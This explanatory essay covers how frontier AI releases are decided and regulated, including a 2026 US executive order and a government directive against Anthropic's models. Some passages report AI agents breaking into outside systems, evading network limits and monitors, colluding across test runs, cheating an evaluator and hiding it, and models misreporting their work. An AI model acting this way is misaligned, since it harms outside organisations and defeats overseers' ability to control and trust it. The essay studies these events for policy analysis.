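# Regulating the release of powerful AI models: why the rules are hard to write and how long consultation takes

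## What is a release decision, and who makes it now?

A release decision is the choice of whether, when, to whom and in what form to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model available. The models at issue are general-purpose programs that companies train on very large amounts of text and other data. They answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Training produces a set of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", and anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Few companies build frontier models, including the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

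These companies mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. Governments have begun to pressure them, and the US government did so openly in June 2026, but a developer in the United States or the European Union generally does not need government permission before selling a new frontier model.

### Four forms of release

A developer can make a model available in four main forms. The practical difference between them is what the developer can still do afterwards.

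| Form | Who uses the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and automated agents | All activity, in principle | Everything | The whole model, at once |
| Trusted partners | A few chosen organisations, under contract | Requests from known users, within the contract's privacy terms | Safeguards, permitted uses, the list of partners | Access, for one partner or all |
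| Access through the developer's servers | Anyone with an account | Requests and answers, mostly by automated means | Safeguards, functions, the version behind the service | Access, for one account or everyone |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Almost nothing | Future versions only | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

Companies routinely withdraw models. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would end access to GPT-5 and o3 through its programming interface, including versions that customers had adapted to their own needs, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 far more abruptly that same month. The US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using the model days after its general release. Anthropic could not restrict it to Americans, so it switched the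 model off worldwide, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq.

In such cases, the developer withdraws only access to the model. Users keep any attack tools they have already obtained from it and any rival models they have trained on its answers. If thieves copy the weights, the developer has no more control over that copy than if it had published the weights.

Monitoring is also weaker than the table might suggest. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors all external use in which the model operates tools. It also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors. Those last results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI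 told the model to try, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of what it does for ordinary users.

Internal use is the easiest form of release to reverse, but a model can do harm before it is withdrawn. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named publicly, played a key role in the attack, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told the Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. OpenAI now requires an evaluation of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it does what people intend and stays within its limits) before staff may use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier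 AI risk* (2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards.

Open weights are the other extreme. Users run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do, and they can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Releasing a corrected version does not replace the copies people already have. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests (PhoneArena, *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, 2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the caution by saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

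Because the forms differ so much in this respect, developers often start with a few users and widen access in steps, which is called staged release. OpenAI did this as early as 2019, when it published a small version of its language model GPT-2 in February and held back the largest until November, citing the risk of misuse.

### How a developer decides

AI companies usually follow a similar procedure. Staff test the most dangerous things the model can do, often on a version without safeguards, and test whether the safeguards hold. They compare the results with a safety policy the company wrote for itself, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and someone in management signs off on the release.

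OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows most of the sequence. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and writing working exploits for them (methods of turning a flaw into an attack), all without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when a person supplies only the goal.

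By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In manual tests led by outside or in-house experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

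The safeguard tests instead measured whether people could get at these abilities, or whether the model would misuse them unprompted. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI relies on further safeguards, such as automated classifiers that detect abuse, to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse. The company also ran tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

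OpenAI's policy allows the release of a model rated Critical but calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", without giving a number for "sufficiently". In the release of 3 September, organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The general version would do defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked exploit writing and other advanced functions, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got those functions first. OpenAI could give users different functions because it kept the model on its own servers.

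Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier, followed its written policy much less closely. Early signs in training worried the company enough that it held its first 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use, which began on 24 February 2026. Its testers then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report published on 7 April, states that the company decided against general release and gave access only to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, who may use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic reasoned that the same skill helps both defenders and attackers, and that defenders should have it first.

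In a footnote to that document, Anthropic states that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, it had assessed catastrophic risks as remaining low, and it expected those from novel chemical and biological weapons to remain low even with general release. The restriction was therefore management's own judgement, and the policy would have allowed it to decide the other way. Anthropic also acknowledged that the evidence had become weaker. The model had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests, so the company relied on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions.

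OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it had shelved the plan. The company said that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up when a task became hard, but had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised action.

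On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI compared both 6.1 and 6.2 with the original Astra. Outsiders cannot tell from those comparisons how far 6.2 improved on 6.1, the model that failed, or exactly what standard a model had to meet for release.

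### Who has the last word

At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on what a new model means for the company's risk assessment. Such clarity is unusual. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most developers used phrases like "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and left it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail. Stelling and her co-authors acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a young industry. They also graded documents, and a developer may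 behave better or worse than its documents describe.

The documents also change. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required the company to determine whether each model needed a fixed set of protections. The version adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk. There may be good reasons for such a revision, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks. But the company is revising a policy that governs its own releases.

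Not all employees trust this arrangement. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that many employees no longer believe the newest internal models can be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Her sources are anonymous, and it is hard to know how representative they are. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic told her that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Neither company has announced a general halt (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026).

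### Law, rules, guidance and promises

Company safety policies of this kind are voluntary commitments, which a company can rewrite. A company that breaks one usually suffers a loss of reputation. A statute is a law that only a legislature can pass or amend. An implementing rule is also binding, but an agency makes it under powers given by a statute and can revise it without new legislation. In guidance, an authority explains to companies how it reads the law or what it considers good practice. Departing from guidance does not in itself break the law, though following it is often the easiest way to show compliance.

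Governments address the release of AI models through executive orders, statutes, voluntary codes and implementing rules, sometimes in combination. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to review certain models before release, and expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to an article on Mondaq. California's statute SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy that also covers internal use. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The European Union's AI Act, also a statute, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which then requires them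 to supply their safety policies to the EU's AI Office. California and the EU have both given some legal weight to documents that the companies write themselves. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, an implementing rule from 2023, require providers whose public services could sway opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. The Measures do not cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China.

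## Why would release decisions need regulation at all?

The laws now in force in the United States and the European Union mostly leave the release decision to the developer. People who want governments to go further argue roughly as follows. Some models can cause severe harm, mostly to people who had no part in releasing them. A developer that holds back a model loses ground to its competitors, so it tends to be less cautious than it should be. Some releases cannot be undone, so a mistake cannot be corrected. In the worst case, the damage may exceed everything the developer owns, so the prospect of lawsuits does not deter it enough.

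Critics dispute every step of this argument. Even if it holds, it shows only that developers should not decide alone, and leaves open whether a public body would decide well.

### The case in 2023, and what has happened since

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave the first full statement of the case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper argues that three problems make frontier models harder to regulate than other software.

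The unexpected capabilities problem is that developers may not know everything a model can do before they release it. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can appear abruptly (researchers dispute how often), and nobody can test for every task. Models also gain abilities after release, when users retrain them, connect them to tools or find better ways of prompting them. The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent a released model from doing harm. Users find ways around the safeguards, and the same request can be legitimate or malicious depending on facts the developer never sees.

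The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread. Training a frontier model costs far more than running one, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Even when developers kept their weights private, others commonly reproduced or improved on their results within one or two years.

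In 2023 the danger from powerful AI models was largely a forecast. Anderljung and his co-authors wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety. The evidence of danger is stronger now, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic found in its own tests that Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended software, and OpenAI found the same of GPT-6 Astra. Both developers have some commercial interest in making their products sound formidable, but they also restricted these models, which cost them sales.

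The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a different kind of evidence because it happened outside any planned test of hacking skill. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a scientific panel set up by the United Nations General Assembly. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but the agents built another within days once testing resumed. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into the live systems of real organisations.

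None of this was a catastrophe, but it shows that developers failed to foresee what their models would do and that outsiders bore some of the harm. It also shows a limit of the case for regulating release. These models did their damage before any customer could use them, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have covered it. Anderljung and his colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested that governments might need to license development as well. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* makes the same point about theft, since a dangerous model can be stolen from a company that has decided not to sell it.

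Legislators have moved more cautiously than was proposed in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that covers the period to June 2026, finds that the most demanding US state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

### Should governments regulate uses instead?

Jeremy Howard, of the AI research group fast.ai, replied to the 2023 proposal within days. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. He therefore wanted governments to regulate what people do with models, especially in high-risk settings such as medicine, and to hold users responsible. He also wanted them to protect the places where harm would occur. If criminals could make a pathogen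 with a benchtop DNA printer, he wrote, securing the printers would be a big job, but a much smaller and less invasive one than restricting the world's computers.

Hardening of this sort has wide support, including from the people Howard was criticising, but there is dispute about whether it is enough. Rules on use work best on users whom a regulator can identify, such as hospitals and banks, and do little about criminal groups, which will ignore requirements such as filing a risk assessment.

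Users are also badly placed to control some risks. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that if a model learns in training to deceive people, its customers will generally be unable to detect this and may be its victims. They also doubt that use-based rules are less burdensome. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required developers, distributors and many business users of AI to produce risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system could materially affect someone's access to work, credit or other services. In their reading, the bill might have covered an employer who merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

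Howard argued that developing a model cannot itself be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This is hard to maintain after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was only testing broke into another company. The testing could be called a "use", but then rules on use would have to apply inside the developer's own laboratory, which is close to what Howard opposed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model, much as governments regulate banks. One reason is that what a model can do increasingly depends on the software around it and on how much computing power it has while it runs. Another is that some of the worst failures, such as an employee sabotaging a company's security systems, are not properties of a model. They think AI services are more like a bank's products than like drugs, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product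 risky overnight, while a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Regulating the company changes whom a rule covers and what inspectors examine, but it does not settle whether a government should be able to stop a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan also take no position on how strict the requirements should be.

### Why liability may not be enough

Howard wrote that most regulation works through liability, where people who do something bad get into trouble. On his account, the maker of a general-purpose tool is not liable for what others do with it, so this kind of liability would barely affect the decision to release a model. Legislators could make developers liable too. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage,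 and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that did not.

This kind of liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it has. An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a release is worth $2 billion to the developer and another $2 billion to its users. It also has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm to other people, and the developer can pay at most $50 billion.

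The developer's expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, while society's is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. The table compares these losses with the gains and repeats the calculation for two other probabilities.

| Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Society's net result | Developer's expected payment | Developer's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | +$3.5 billion | $0.05 billion | +$1.95 billion |
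| 1% | $5 billion | −$1 billion | $0.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| 5% | $25 billion | −$21 billion | $2.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

Society breaks even on a release at 0.8% and the developer at 4%, so a rule can improve on the developer's decision only between those two figures. At 1%, for example, the developer releases the model even though society can expect to lose by it. At 0.1%, the release is good for everyone on average, and a regulator would be wrong to block it. At 5%, the developer holds back without any rule.

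Making the developer pay more would narrow the gap, but would create a smaller problem by making the developer too cautious. A company that had to cover the full $500 billion would refuse any release with more than a 0.4% chance of disaster, because it would weigh all of the harm against only its own $2 billion of the benefit. It would withhold models with a 0.4% to 0.8% chance of disaster, even though society would be better off having them.

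Unlike in the example, managers care about their reputations and consciences as well as expected profit. Courts may also struggle to establish that a particular model contributed to an attack, which would weaken liability further. The $500 billion should include only harm that would not have happened without the release. If people can already get a similar model elsewhere, the release adds much less risk, and some of its benefits are smaller too.

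The example's largest omission is that nobody knows the probability. A tenfold error would reverse the answer, and current tests of dangerous capabilities do not come close to measuring such odds. A regulator would face the same uncertainty as the developer, and its only advantage in the example is that it counts the other $450 billion. It may also be biased toward delay, since the public tends to blame officials for a disaster they allowed but rarely for a useful product they delayed.

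### Does competition punish the developer that waits?

Suppose the developer in the example could cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1% by working on safeguards for a few more months. That work would prevent $4.5 billion in expected harm to society but save the developer only $0.45 billion. If the developer would lose more than $0.45 billion in business to rivals during the delay, it does better by releasing at once.

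The Centre for Future Generations cites a similar case from outside the AI industry, the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overly cautious beside competitors' vehicles.

AI developers sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so competition doesn't make restraint impossible. What companies are willing to promise in advance is better evidence for the weaker claim that they can't be relied on to wait.

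From 2023 Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as an unconditional pledge to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

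The pledge had never been quite unconditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the second version of the policy that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, the same level of danger without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had thought an actual pause was unlikely even before the change.

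Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. It makes no promise to wait if a rival is close behind and careless, which is the situation where voluntary restraint will fail, according to the argument for regulation.

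Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new version. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected, and it could not tell whether some models had crossed one. It also doubted that a single company could provide some of the protections that the most capable future models would need, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger costly measures. They accept the collective action argument and prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. Still, the argument deserves some suspicion because it releases the company from an expensive commitment, and they note that if Anthropic believed it, the company ought to be pushing harder for regulation.

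In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework under which large developers would have to submit to outside evaluation and test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three (Anthropic, 2026). The company said there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, and called for going "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" (Quartz, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that the company asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a rigorous federal one.

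OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws, including California's SB-53, into federal law. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and both committed their companies to admitting outside evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the difficulty is that each company can slow only its own development. They add that investors have already funded rapid development, citing an estimate that Anthropic alone had entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

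### Would approval rules protect the incumbents?

When large companies ask for regulation, people reasonably wonder what they gain from it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Howard had argued in 2023 that licensing protects dominant companies because newcomers must get permission before they can compete, and that it gives the industry a reason to capture the licensing board. Anderljung and his colleagues conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and warned that a regulator with too little expertise would depend on the companies it supervised.

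One remedy is to exempt smaller developers. Anthropic's proposal would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a similar spending test as an illustration. An exemption would spare start-ups the paperwork, but a start-up that succeeded would have to meet the full requirements just as it became a serious rival.

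Exemptions do not address Howard's deeper worry about power. If the public can use only restricted versions, the few people with access to the full model have a large advantage over everyone else, including governments. But a gap of this kind opened in 2026 without any licensing law, when Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview and OpenAI chose who got Astra's strongest cyber functions. A badly designed rule could widen the gap, but a good one could at least require a company to justify its choice of users.

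The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that an approval agency would bring political favouritism as well as regulatory capture. Officials could punish companies they disliked, which is especially worrying when the product generates speech. But it found the US government's informal interventions of 2026 in some ways worse than a formal approval process, in which officials would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals. It asked Congress for a statute that applies only to significant risks and limits the regulators' powers. A government without release rules may still interfere with releases, and companies then have less protection.

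### The costs of waiting

A developer that delays releasing a model can still release it later, but it can't take back open weights once it has published them. This makes it worth waiting for better information, especially if the information is likely to arrive soon. Anderljung and his colleagues compare such a delay to how security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the affected company has had time to fix it.

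However, a rule that restrains one developer is useful only until somebody steals, copies or matches the model. In the examples from 2023, that took from a week to about two years. Howard concluded that controlling the spread of models is futile and that openness is safer, because many more people could then use the best tools to find and counter threats.

He has a point about defence, particularly in cybersecurity, where attackers and the engineers who repair flaws use the same skill to find them. In the illustrative case above, the release at 1% costs society $1 billion on balance. If defenders could use the same model to reduce the chance of another $500 billion attack by 0.2 percentage points, that benefit would be worth $1 billion and cancel the loss. A regulator that looked only at the harm a release might cause would get such cases wrong.

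Staged release, which Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, is meant to secure the defensive benefit first. It protects people who rely on the chosen organisations' software, but a small hospital running its own outdated systems would still have to wait for the tool and may be attacked in the meantime.

### Would restraint hand the lead to another country?

Countries face a similar problem to companies. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely. If American developers wait and Chinese ones do not, the world may get the same dangerous capabilities a little later and from a government Americans trust less.

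How much a rule reduces a developer's lead over rivals depends on what the rule delays. A developer waiting for permission to sell a model can often keep using it for research, so a short review before public release would reduce its lead less than a limit on training would. The developer would still lose revenue, which pays for the next model. Security requirements may even protect the lead, since a rival that steals the weights avoids the cost of training.

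Some proponents would link domestic rules to international ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that countries should be able to import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier models. He acknowledged that building such institutions could take years or decades. Until they exist, the risk of falling behind other countries is a good reason to keep national reviews short and limited to a few models. It is a weaker reason to have no reviews, because a catastrophe caused by a domestic model would hurt the country even if it led the race.

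### What "eventually" means

Few proponents have asked for approval regulation of every frontier model straight away. In 2023 Anderljung and his colleagues thought licensing would be warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. Licensing that year's models might have been too burdensome. They also wanted governments to invest first in safety standards, test methods and expert staff, because premature rules could entrench poor practices and hamper safety research.

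In the progression Belfield describes, companies first share the results of their own safety tests with the government, and independent bodies then run tests as well. Regulators could eventually use the results to decide whether to authorise the release of potentially high-risk models. Anthropic's framework likewise lets policymakers begin with a lighter approach and revisit it as models advance and outside evaluators gain experience. The timing of regulation therefore depends mostly on these conditions, though Amodei wrote in June 2026 that early government action was already "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

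Sceptics differ on what regulation they would accept. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to produce evidence, because researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. The Cato Institute would accept a narrow statute with strong checks but still regards drug-style approval as a bad template for AI. Howard would accept rules on high-risk uses, and safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, but he names no level of danger at which he would accept licensing. His objection to licensing grows with the danger, because he is more afraid of a small group controlling AI models when the models are more powerful, so better evidence about capabilities would not settle that disagreement.

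At the end of 2026, the proponents' own conditions are only partly met. There is now serious evidence that large-scale harm is possible in cybersecurity, although the incidents so far have been small by comparison. Leading developers say that their own promises will not be enough. The laws that require them to publish safety policies are too new for anyone to show that they have failed. The supporting institutions are furthest behind. Anthropic calls for mandatory outside evaluation but acknowledges in the same framework that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The case for a power to block releases is therefore further along than the institutions needed to use it well. Because those institutions take time to build, this is an argument for starting on the rules now and keeping any such power narrow at first.

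## What happened when the US government intervened without settled rules?

In 2026, the US government began deciding who could use some of the newest frontier models. Congress had not passed a law for this, and officials published no criteria. They acted quickly, sometimes within days, and left companies and customers to work out the rules afterwards.

### The Mythos refusal and the unsigned order

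In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and it soon wanted to add more companies. The White House refused, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it was unclear what legal power the White House had to stop the company. The European Union had been pressing for access for important European firms, and Anthropic was willing to give it. Mowshowitz could not tell whether US officials were worried about security or wanted to punish the Europeans. He also relayed a warning from the policy analyst Neil Chilson that informal decisions like this one favour companies with connections, although Chilson thought this particular refusal did little harm.

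Until then the government's regular reviews had been voluntary and carried no consequences. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, had agreements to examine models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had just added Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The White House then prepared an executive order for President Trump to sign on 21 May. According to a press report carried by The Portland Medium, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed the text privately with officials, and some companies wanted a review as short as 14 days. A May draft allowed 90 days. Trump did not sign the order, and Your AI Reference (2026), citing the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the withdrawal to fears that it would weaken the United States against China. Twelve days later he signed an order that allowed 30 days for review. Its cyber defence provisions match the draft published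 by Gizmodo almost word for word.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government systems and critical infrastructure. Section 3, about a page long, deals with frontier models. It gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary review framework.

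| Question | Provision in the order | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered", using the classified tests | The threshold, and any danger other than cyber capabilities |
| How long does the government have? | Up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners" | When the period starts, and how long the partner stage may last |
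| Who gets early access? | The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together | How they should choose |
| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing | Whether officials may ask for a delay, and on what grounds |
| Can anyone challenge a decision? | The order creates no rights that a court could enforce | Any other form of appeal |

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. Many summaries wrongly describe the period as a review before public release, which comes later. If the government gets a model on 1 September and the partners get it on 1 October, the public might get it the next day or the next year, because the order sets no limit on the time in between. The order therefore gives a company no basis for expecting to sell its model 30 days after handing it to the government.

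Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. However, that disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws, including the export-control laws that the government used ten days later.

The order told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" but did not require them to publish a draft or consult anyone else. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, pointed out other weaknesses. Reviews might miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or 30 days was too short. Holding sensitive details of many models in federal systems would also make those systems more attractive to attackers.

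### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, while the agencies were still at work, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme of trusted partners, for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security authorities but did not explain the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

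Most of what is known about the administration's reasons comes from officials who spoke to reporters. One told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold back the models. The official said Fable had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which relays these remarks, adds that a reported way around the safeguards seemed to have alarmed the government.

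Researchers at Amazon had found that weakness. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and it described the flaws as minor and already known. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration, and that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is right, the weakness gave attackers almost nothing they did not already have. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published an analysis to compare it with.

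The dispute ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners", but Fortune (2026) reported that he mentioned no change for Fable in his letter. Anthropic trained an additional automated filter, which it says stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

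Press accounts give the length of the episode as 18 or 19 days, and either can be correct. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June, but Fable's users waited 19 days for access, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives 19 days for the controls, which is one too many.

Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. About two weeks later, a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not give approvals for AI releases.

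### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

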